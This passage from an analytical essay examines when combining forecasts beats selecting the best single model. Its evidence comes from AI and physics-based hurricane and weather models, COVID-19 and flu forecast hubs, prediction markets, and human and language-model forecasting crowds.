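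GDMI is the mean position from a 50-run ensemble of one AI system, while EMXI is a single run, so some of GDMI's lead over EMXI may come from averaging. Averaging can make a large difference. In the Atlantic at 72 hours, the GFS ensemble mean had an error of 100.4, compared with 128.6 for the main single GFS run, though the two were almost equal in the eastern Pacific. GDMI is more comparable to the GFS ensemble mean than to EMXI, and its 72-hour error in the Atlantic was still a third lower than that of the GFS mean.

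GDMI had no record of real-time forecasts from earlier seasons, so nobody could have selected it on that basis. According to TechSpot, Google DeepMind's site began publishing its cyclone forecasts only in June 2025. The model became available to NHC after the season had started, so the tables above leave out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific. A forecaster who chose a model by its performance in past seasons would have picked an older one, and HCCA's track forecasts beat those of all the older models.

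Choosing a model just because it was an AI model was also risky. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that in 2025, ECMWF's AI model was about as good as GDMI at forecasting track but worse than simple climatology at forecasting intensity. ECMWF introduced a correction for the model's single-run version in August 2026.

### Results from 2026

GDMI had a track record by the end of 2025, so the 2026 season tests whether choosing it in advance works. Lowry, a hurricane specialist, published figures for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific compiled by James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. Through 6 September, GDMI had the lowest track errors of all the publicly available guidance compared, and its five-day track errors were up to 30% lower than the official forecast's. For intensity, HCCA had the lowest errors, and GDMI's were about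 the same as the official forecast's.

Selecting the previous year's leader worked for track, though it would have worked less well at five days in the Atlantic, where HCCA had the better record in 2025. In 2026, GDMI's advantage over HCCA was especially large at four and five days, although Franklin's figures combine the basins. For intensity, selection based on the 2025 Atlantic results would have favoured GDMI at most lead times, but HCCA did better in 2026.

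These figures exclude ECMWF's physics-based and AI models, so they don't show that GDMI beat every alternative. They also include no Atlantic hurricanes. The first of the season, Isaias, formed in October (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

Combining forecasts can fail to correct errors that the models share, as happened with Isaias, which struck the Florida Panhandle as a Category 2 hurricane. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports that the physics-based ensembles from ECMWF and the GFS both placed the landfall too far west and at least a day too late. Averaging them would have left most of that error. Three days ahead, Google's models predicted the landfall time to within a few hours, and the AI ensembles from ECMWF and the GFS also did much better than their physics-based counterparts.

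Lowry reports in the same article, dated 16 October, that for the season so far GDMI was still more accurate than the official track forecast in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific.

By then, the simple consensus averages for both track and intensity included GDMI, according to the National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models*, dated 1 June 2026. Two versions of that document carry the same date, and only one includes GDMI among HCCA's inputs, so it is unclear for how much of the season HCCA used it. If HCCA used GDMI all season, a weighted combination that included the best model for track was still less accurate than that model alone.

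A simple average can quite possibly be less accurate than its best member when that member is much better than the rest. The simple track average has six listed members, so GDMI has a weight of one sixth. In the Atlantic in 2025, the three-day errors of the other members with published results were 1.5 to 1.6 times as large as GDMI's. Suppose all five others have error standard deviations 1.5 times GDMI's, and every pair of models has the same error correlation. The average then beats GDMI only if that correlation is below about 0.40.

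NHC doesn't publish the correlations, but TVCA's three-day error in the Atlantic was only 2% below that of the best conventional model, which suggests that its members' errors were strongly correlated. Giving GDMI more than a sixth of the weight would relax the condition. HCCA can do this, but in early 2026 it had only one season of GDMI's real-time forecasts to train on.

NHC aims for consistency as well as accuracy. Evacuations depend on its forecasts, so forecasters avoid large changes between updates until they are confident that the models' shift is real. From 2023 to 2025, the official Atlantic track forecasts at four and five days changed less between updates than those from TVCA or HCCA. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, GDMI had much lower track errors than the official forecast, but its early forecasts changed far more between updates.

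### Splitting the CRPS into skill and diversity

For UK weather, the Met Office and the University of Exeter have tested blends that include an AI ensemble. Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, combined temperature forecasts from three ensembles:

- MOGREPS-UK is the Met Office's detailed physics-based ensemble for the UK.
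- IFS is ECMWF's global physics-based ensemble.
- AIFS-CRPS is ECMWF's AI ensemble, which its developers trained to minimise the CRPS.

A linear pool blended the forecasts, giving 80% of the weight to the more accurate model at each lead time and 20% to the other. From November 2024 to January 2025, the blend of MOGREPS-UK and AIFS-CRPS had a lower CRPS than either model at every lead time from one to five days. The same was true in July 2025, and for wind speed in winter.

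To find out where the gain came from, they split the CRPS in the same way that the ambiguity decomposition splits squared error. Applying the split to F(t), the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than t, and adding up the results over all values of t gives

CRPS of blend = Σ wᵢ CRPSᵢ − Σ wᵢwⱼ Cᵢⱼ

where the second sum covers each pair of models once, and

Cᵢⱼ = ∫ (Fᵢ(t) − Fⱼ(t))² dt

The first term measures the members' skill and the second their diversity, which, like the spread of point forecasts, doesn't depend on the outcome.

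For two models, the split also shows when the weaker one is worth adding. Let Δ be the gap between their average CRPS values, C their average disagreement, and w the weight on the weaker model. Then

CRPS of blend = CRPS of better model + wΔ − w(1 − w)C

The blend beats the better model if Δ is less than (1 − w)C. The best weight on the weaker model is (1 − Δ/C)/2, which is positive whenever Δ is less than C. A weaker model can therefore improve the blend if its distributions differ enough from the better model's to make up for its lower skill.

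At two days ahead, the diversity term equalled about 12% of the blend's CRPS for MOGREPS-UK with AIFS-CRPS, 11% for MOGREPS-UK with IFS, and 9% for IFS with AIFS-CRPS. With weights of 80% and 20%, the 12% means that C was about 0.75 times the blend's CRPS. With that much disagreement, AIFS-CRPS could have had a CRPS up to about 60% higher than that of MOGREPS-UK before giving it a 20% weight made the blend worse than MOGREPS-UK alone.

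The two ECMWF ensembles were the least diverse pair, even though one uses AI and the other physics. The AI ensemble, AIFS-CRPS, was trained on a record of past weather that ECMWF produced with a version of the physics-based IFS, so the two may share some errors.

Most of the difference between the blends came from the skill of the individual models, although Sop Nkuiate and colleagues stress the value of diversity. MOGREPS-UK was the most accurate model for the first four days, and the only blend without it, which combined the two ECMWF ensembles, did worst at nearly all lead times. Blending MOGREPS-UK with AIFS-CRPS instead of IFS made little difference to overall accuracy.

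A three-model blend of 50% MOGREPS-UK, 30% IFS and 20% AIFS-CRPS was the most accurate, especially from day two to day five. Its spread also matched its errors best. This fits Weigel and colleagues' explanation, because the individual ensembles were too narrow.

The gains aren't strictly out of sample, because the researchers chose which model got 80% of the weight by comparing scores over the same months they used to evaluate the blend. Someone working in real time could have chosen the wrong model, most likely around day five, when MOGREPS-UK lost its lead. The models were probably close in accuracy at that point, so the mistake would have made the blend only slightly worse. Fixed weights of 80% and 20% are also much less prone to overfitting than freely estimated weights.

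In a separate test, the researchers calibrated AIFS-CRPS and a global Met Office ensemble, then blended them with equal weights. Calibrating them first made the blend more accurate, and calibrating the blend itself improved it further, especially at short lead times. Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem explains why the second calibration can help.

### Does a strong AI model still gain from weaker ones?

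In most of the UK comparisons, the AI ensemble was less accurate than the physics-based model, so the comparisons mainly show that adding an AI ensemble can improve a strong physics-based model. Day five offers limited evidence that a physics-based model can also improve a more accurate AI ensemble. By then, AIFS-CRPS was more accurate than MOGREPS-UK and got 80% of the weight, but the blend still beat AIFS-CRPS alone.

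A stronger AI model leaves less room for improvement. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of Google's AI ensembles with IFS on temperatures over land worldwide in 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 had a CRPS 25% lower than IFS, and the older GenCast had one 17% lower. Statistical correction lowered the CRPS of IFS by 14%, so comparing the AI models with raw IFS overstates their lead over a weather centre's final forecast.

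The AI ensembles were also well calibrated, while the IFS ensemble's spread was too narrow. Of the record-breaking heat events in the test, 39–45% were hotter than every IFS run, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. Part of the traditional gain from multi-model ensembles comes from widening overconfident forecasts. A well-calibrated AI ensemble doesn't need that correction, so adding other models improves it only if their errors cancel some of its own.

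Wessel and colleagues didn't test any blends, but the formula for two models can be used to estimate the benefit roughly. Suppose that WeatherNext 2 and the raw IFS disagree as much, relative to their scores, as the two ECMWF ensembles did over the UK. The best weight on IFS would then be about 20%, and the blend's CRPS would be about 2% lower than that of WeatherNext 2 alone. This is only an illustration, because the models and regions differ, but it suggests that a much weaker model can still help a little if given a small weight. Equal weights would make the forecast worse than WeatherNext 2 alone.

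According to Sop Nkuiate and colleagues, Trotta and colleagues found in 2025 that adding ECMWF's single-run AI model improved a blend of physics-based models, even when the AI model was less accurate than their physics-based model.

### Combining AI models with each other

Forecasters can also combine several AI models of similar quality. *MoWE* (Chakraborty, Maulik and colleagues, 2025) combines Pangu, Aurora and FCN3 in a "mixture of weather experts". A neural network takes their forecasts as input and sets separate weights for each variable at every point on the globe. The weights at each point sum to one, and the network also adds a correction for biases the models share.

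The network was trained on forecasts for 1980 to 2014 and tested on 2015. For forecasts two days ahead, its root mean squared error was up to 10% lower than the best individual model's. It also beat the simple average of the three models for every variable and lead time tested.

In the first hours, the best individual model was more accurate than the simple average, but after one to two days the average beat all three models. The network likewise relied heavily on Aurora, the most accurate model, at six hours, but spread the weight more evenly by 24 to 48 hours.

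Three features of the test probably make combining look better than it would against the strongest alternatives:

- The network corrected biases, while the individual models had no such correction. Some of the 10% may come from that step alone.
- FCN3 produces an ensemble, but the test used just one of its runs. The mean of many FCN3 runs would have been a harder single-system benchmark, because squared error favours averages over individual runs.
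- The comparison covers one year, and that year isn't new to all the models. Pangu's developers trained it on data from 1979 to 2017, which include the test year.

The network beat the simple average, even though estimated weights often lose to equal ones in economics. It learned from 35 years of global forecasts and could find patterns that recur across thousands of places. A version with about a third as many parameters was almost as accurate, with a surface temperature error of 0.681 °C instead of 0.680 °C. This suggests that the amount of data mattered more than the size of the network. Hurricane forecasters have far fewer cases, and their models can change between seasons.

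## Evidence from epidemics and questions about world events

Weather centres can score their models on years of past storms. When COVID-19 reached the United States in early 2020, dozens of teams began forecasting it with models that had no track record, so there was at first no basis for selecting one model or weighting several. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts set up a forecast hub to collect the teams' forecasts in one format and combine them. By May 2022 it held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

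### How a hub merges forecasts

Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, describe the weekly routine:

1. Each team submits predictive distributions for the states it covers, one to four weeks ahead. A distribution consists of 23 quantiles for deaths and seven for cases.
2. The hub checks the files and rejects those with negative counts or quantiles in the wrong order.
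3. For each place, week and probability level, the hub takes the median of the teams' quantiles. Together these medians form the ensemble's distribution.
4. The hub publishes the ensemble, and the CDC bases its official forecasts on it.

This is quantile averaging with the median in place of the mean. The hub used the mean until July 2020, but software errors and faulty data occasionally led a team to submit an absurd forecast. If five teams' 90th percentiles for weekly deaths are 120, 130, 140, 150 and 2,000, their mean is 508 and their median is 140.

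A set of quantiles doesn't give a full density, so the hubs use the weighted interval score (WIS), which approximates the CRPS. For an outcome y and K quantiles qₖ at probability levels τₖ,

WIS = (1/K) Σ 2(1{y ≤ qₖ} − τₖ)(qₖ − y)

and lower is better. At the 90th percentile, an outcome 10 above the quantile adds 18 to the sum and an outcome 10 below it adds only 2, because outcomes should rarely exceed that quantile. The relative WIS compares a model with a baseline that projects the latest count forward. It also adjusts for the different weeks and places that teams chose to forecast.

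### The COVID-19 ensemble and its members

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models of US deaths, including the ensemble and the baseline, over 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021.

| Model | Relative WIS | Outcomes inside 50% interval | Outcomes inside 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 53% | 90% |
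| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 56% | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 47% | 86% |
| OliverWyman-Navigator | 0.72 | 45% | 82% |
| Median of the 26 other models | 0.89 | – | – |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 51% | 88% |

No team beat the ensemble over the whole period, so even choosing the best single model in hindsight would not have done better. The ensemble's score was 31% lower than the median model's but only 3% lower than the best model's. The 3% lead is weak evidence, because errors in neighbouring states and successive weeks tend to be correlated and the teams forecast different sets of weeks.

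The ensemble was the most consistent model. It was the only one to rank in the top half for more than 75% of the outcomes it forecast, and the only one to beat the baseline in every location. But it made the best forecast less often than any other model. A median forecast is rarely the highest or lowest in the group, so some model is usually closer to the truth, but which model that is varies from one forecast to the next.

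The ensemble had its worst week for one-week-ahead forecasts in January 2021, when 9 of the 26 other models beat it, and its worst week for four-week-ahead forecasts in December 2020, when 15 of 26 did. Most models forecast too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling, and combining them couldn't remove this shared error. During some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of the outcomes.

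### Equal weights or trained weights

Once the teams had a track record, the hub could give more weight to the better ones. Ray and colleagues tested this by selecting the ten models with the lowest relative WIS over the previous 12 weeks and giving each a weight proportional to exp(−θ × relative WIS). Each week, they chose the θ that minimised the ensemble's recent WIS. θ works like the learning rate in exponential weighting. At θ = 5, a model with a relative WIS of 0.6 gets about seven times the weight of one with a relative WIS of 1.

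Researchers developed a method for weighting models in a COVID-19 ensemble using data up to April 2021, when trained weights beat equal ones for both cases and deaths. The researchers then ran the method, unchanged, on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. For US deaths, the trained ensemble still beat the equal-weight median. For US cases it did worse than the median, with a mean weighted interval score (lower is better) about 2,400 higher. In Europe it did worse for both cases and deaths.

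Results for deaths and cases differed because past accuracy predicted future accuracy better for deaths than for cases. Reported cases give early warning of deaths, and a few teams used them well throughout. Training the ensemble identified UMass-MechBayes and Karlen-pypm, the two best individual models in Cramer and colleagues' table, so a forecaster who had selected either one would also have done well.

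Case forecasts have no comparable early signal. In July 2021 Karlen-pypm was the only model to predict the rapid growth of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by far, so the trained ensemble gave it more weight. When the wave began to subside a few weeks later, Karlen-pypm predicted further growth and had the worst score. The same thing happened with another model, JHUAPL-Bucky, during the Omicron wave in January 2022. The forecasters needed several weeks of outcomes to learn which model was best, and by that time it was no longer the best model.

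Ray and colleagues later found, retrospectively, that limiting any one model to 20–30% of the weight would have made the trained case forecasts much better. The hub adopted a 30% limit for its trained ensembles in January 2022. They suggest a different explanation for Europe, where about half of the models covered only a few countries, so the "top ten" in many places contained only a few forecasts.

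### Averaging probabilities or quantiles

The hubs' rule discards most of the disagreement between teams, which a linear pool would keep. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, used simulated epidemics to find out when that matters. Four models predicted an outbreak among 1,000 people, with different assumptions about how easily the disease spreads. In one version, two models also assumed that immunity fades, so people can catch the disease again, while the other two assumed it lasts. Howerton and colleagues merged the forecasts with equal weights and scored them by CRPS on 1,000 simulated outcomes for each of ten possible futures.

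For the total number of cases in a year, the linear pool scored better than quantile averaging on 84% of the outcomes when the models disagreed about immunity. If immunity lasts, the total can't exceed 1,000. If it fades, the total is often between 1,500 and 2,000. The linear pool has a peak of probability in each of these ranges. Quantile averaging moves the upper peak to between 1,000 and 1,500, where both sets of models put little probability.

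For the highest weekly number of cases, quantile averaging was better on 54% of the outcomes. The first wave peaks before immunity has time to fade, so here the models differed mainly in their assumed rate of spread. When the true rate was the average of the four assumed rates, quantile averaging was better on 71% of outcomes.

Howerton and colleagues therefore recommend the linear pool for rival hypotheses and quantile averaging for noisy versions of the same forecast. The simulation somewhat favours both methods because it generated outcomes with the same equations the models used. In a real epidemic, every model may be wrong about how the disease spreads.

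### Rankings of flu models

The CDC has run a similar contest for influenza, called FluSight, since 2013. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten seasons up to 2024–25. The CDC's ensemble ranked among the best forecasts every year, while no type of model was consistently better than the others. Teams that had taken part for longer tended to be more accurate, so a team's experience was of some help in choosing a model.

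Scores from the previous season could still mislead. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that the model Influpaint ranked 24th of 27 by mean WIS in 2023–24 and, after its developers improved it, first of 36 in 2024–25. A forecaster selecting on past scores would not have picked it. It ranked 11th by relative WIS in 2024–25, so whether it was the best model in hindsight depends on the measure.

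### Forecasting models written by AI

In September 2025, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues at Google reported single models that scored better than the COVID-19 hub's ensemble, in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*. They built the models with a system called Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). A language model writes a forecasting program, the system scores it on past data, and the language model rewrites the more promising programs. Each search produced about 2,000 programs.

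The main test covered US hospital admissions in the 2024–25 season. For each forecasting period, ERA searched for the program with the best WIS over the preceding six weeks and used it to forecast the following weeks. The selected programs had a mean WIS of 26, compared with 29 for the hub's ensemble.

The test was retrospective. ERA chose each program on outcomes from before the forecast period, but the researchers used hospital data as they stood on 1 May 2025, after months of corrections. The hub's teams had worked with the first published figures. If hospitals report late, the latest count is too low, and a team that extrapolates from it will forecast too few admissions. ERA's programs did not face this problem because they started from the corrected count.

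In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) obtained the forecasts and sorted them by how much the latest count later changed. Values below 1 in the last column mean that ERA did better.

| Later change in latest count | Share of forecasts | ERA's WIS divided by the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
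| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All | 100% | 0.89 |

ERA and the ensemble were equally accurate where the first figures were almost right. The nine combinations of state and week with the largest corrections, out of 1,430, account for 20% of ERA's overall lead. Bracher and Funk attribute nearly all of the 11% gain to the revised data. By their account, ERA's selected programs were about as accurate as the ensemble, which is still a good result for a selected model.

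Aygün and colleagues also reported 14 modelling strategies that beat the ensemble, ten of which were hybrids. They made each hybrid by having a language model compare two existing methods and then having ERA write a program that used the strengths of both. One hybrid combined a model of how infections spread with a statistical model of recent trends. Of 26 hybrids, 11 scored better than both of the methods they combined.

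Like a forecast combination, a hybrid draws on several models' ideas, but it isn't a combination because it is one program that produces one forecast. The evidence for the 14 strategies is weaker than the evidence from the main test. It comes from three forecast dates in April 2025, again with revised data, and the 14 are the winners from a larger group that the researchers tried on those same dates.

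### The 2025–26 season

Google then submitted forecasts to the hubs in real time, so they could not use later corrections. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, report that Google's forecasts consistently matched or beat the CDC hubs' ensembles for flu, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). According to Bracher and Funk, Google's forecasts ranked first for all three diseases.

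This time Google submitted an ensemble. ERA wrote models that used different methods, and the team merged their forecasts instead of selecting one. The season therefore shows that a combination of AI-written models can be at least as good as a combination of models from many human teams, but not that a single model can.

The flu comparison probably also involves overlapping sets of models. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* lists Google's ensemble among the contributing models, so Google's forecasts were available to the hub's ensemble as one input among many. As with the hurricane averages that included Google DeepMind's model, a rule that treats all its members alike can't gain much from one that is much better than the rest.

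Google Research (2026) notes that Nicholas Reich, who runs the public rankings for flu and COVID-19, consulted on the project. Reich also co-wrote the paper by Martinson and colleagues. His involvement leaves little room for bias in the scores themselves, because the forecasts were on file before the outcomes. The choice of measure may matter more, because the rankings apply the WIS to the logarithms of the counts, which gives large states and high peaks less influence than the ordinary WIS does.

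### A prediction market as an extra member

*Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) tests whether people who bet on flu numbers know something that the models miss. It compares prices on Polymarket, where users trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, with the FluSight ensemble in 16 weekly markets on US flu hospitalisations between January and May 2026.

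The market scored worse than most individual FluSight models, and worse than the ensemble on every measure. Dudley and Magdaleno searched for the mixture of market and ensemble that would have scored best. The best weight on the market was zero for the Brier and log scores and 18% for the CRPS, which improved only from 1.885 to 1.873.

A weight of zero means that the market's forecasts were less accurate than the ensemble's and didn't differ from them enough to compensate. Some of the difference was error, since traders in the first market put 7.8% of the probability on totals below the number of hospitalisations already recorded.

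Traders staked only $15,000–25,000 in a typical week, compared with about $3.7 billion on the 2024 US presidential election, so the result is weak evidence about busier markets. Dudley and Magdaleno also averaged each market's score over the whole time it was open. They think this favored the market, because late prices reflect news that arrived after the ensemble's forecast, but early prices may have reflected less news than the forecast did.

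### Crowds of people

Questions about elections, wars and treaties usually have yes-or-no answers, which limits how much averaging can lower the Brier score. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening. Someone who knows this still has an expected Brier score of 0.21, because the event either happens or doesn't. If each forecaster's probability also contains an independent error with a variance of 0.02, each has an expected score of 0.23, and the correlation between any two forecasters' total errors (forecast minus outcome) is 0.21/0.23, or 0.91. Averaging an unlimited number of these forecasts removes all the independent error but lowers the expected score by only 9%, to 0.21.

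The largest test of human crowds on such questions was a tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock and Gardner (2015) describe it in *Superforecasting*. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, had about 2,800 volunteers in the early years. In the second year its most accurate volunteer, Doug Lorch, beat the simple average of a control group by more than 60%. He was also the only volunteer to beat the project's best combination, which gave more weight to forecasters with good records and extremized the result, moving it closer to 0% or 100%.

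The best individual in hindsight therefore did far better than a simple average, but almost nobody beat a well-built combination. Lorch had come fifth in the first year, so anyone who chose that year's leader would have picked someone else.

Selecting a group worked much better. The project put the top 2% of its volunteers into teams and called them superforecasters. About 70% of them were still in the top 2% a year later, compared with the 2% expected by luck alone. These rankings were much more stable than those of the economists in the *Wall Street Journal* survey, perhaps because each volunteer answered many separate questions in a year, while the economists' errors in any half-year came largely from the same few surprises.

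### Language models and people

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, asked twelve language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to give probabilities for 31 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament, and took the median answer to each. The medians had a mean Brier score of 0.20, close to the 0.19 of a crowd of 925 people, and the difference was not statistically significant. With only 31 questions, the test could have missed a fairly large difference. It also compared one crowd with another, so it doesn't show how either would compare with the best single forecaster.

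The twelve models shared a bias toward yes. Their average probability was well above 50%, although the questions resolved almost evenly between yes and no. Adding more models of the same kind would not have corrected the bias. All twelve are now long out of date.

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, tested whether a language model's forecasts can improve a human crowd's. Their system, based on GPT-4, searched for news before answering. Its Brier score was 0.179, the human crowd's was 0.149, and a weighted average of the two sets of forecasts scored 0.146.

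These three scores are enough to estimate the correlation between the errors. The formula for the CRPS of a two-model weather blend also holds for the Brier score, with C as the mean squared difference between the forecasts. Assuming the system's weight was close to optimal, that weight was about 0.23 and C was about 0.056. If both forecasts were also unbiased, the correlation between their errors was about 0.83. With this value of C, an equal-weight average would have scored 0.150, no better than the crowd alone.

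At a correlation of 0.83, averaging any number of equally accurate forecasters can lower the Brier score by at most 17%. Much of that correlation comes from the unpredictable part of the outcomes, which better models can't reduce, as in the example of the event with a 30% chance.

Single models have improved a lot since then. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores models on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In October 2025, the institute reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. It projected that models would match the superforecasters around November 2026, so the group's lead has probably shrunk or disappeared.

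### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Companies train their language models on much of the same text, so combining several models may improve little on using one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

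Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and between accurate models. Some wrong answers are nearly right, and models that interpret the question correctly tend to choose them, so accurate models could agree without copying one another's faults.

Researchers can't calculate the variance floor from the 60%, because that figure leaves out how often the models are wrong together. Suppose two models each get 20% of the questions wrong. If they err independently, both are wrong on 4% of the questions and the correlation between their errors is 0. If they always err on the same questions, both are wrong on 20% and the correlation is 1. In either case, they could agree on 60% of their joint mistakes. To calculate the floor for event forecasts, researchers need each model's probabilities and the outcomes.

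*Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) studied how 25 language models behaved on 350 questions from seven benchmarks, and chose three models that complemented one another. On two sets of forecasting questions from outside those benchmarks, the three beat a vote of all 25, with 88% fewer model calls and about 80% lower cost. They also beat random groups of three, so the gain came from which models were chosen, not just from using fewer.

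The formula for equally accurate models shows how this can happen. If each model has an error variance of 1, averaging 25 models with a correlation of 0.83 gives an error variance of 0.84, while averaging three models with a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.67. The effect can be even stronger in a vote, because 13 near-identical models out of 25 decide every question.

A vote of 25 models is easier to beat than the best of them. The forecasting questions were also about events that had already happened, so some models may have learned the outcomes during training.

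*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) is about combining weaker language models to get better forecasts. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) examines how the value of adding a model to other forecasts depends on their relative competence.

At a correlation of 0.83, the weaker of two forecasters should get a positive weight if its Brier score is less than roughly 45% higher than the other's. An equal-weight average beats the better forecaster only if the gap is below about 19%. In Halawi and colleagues' test, the language model's score was 20% higher than the human crowd's, so the model helped only with a small weight. If language models overtake human crowds and the correlation stays the same, the same limits will apply to the crowds.
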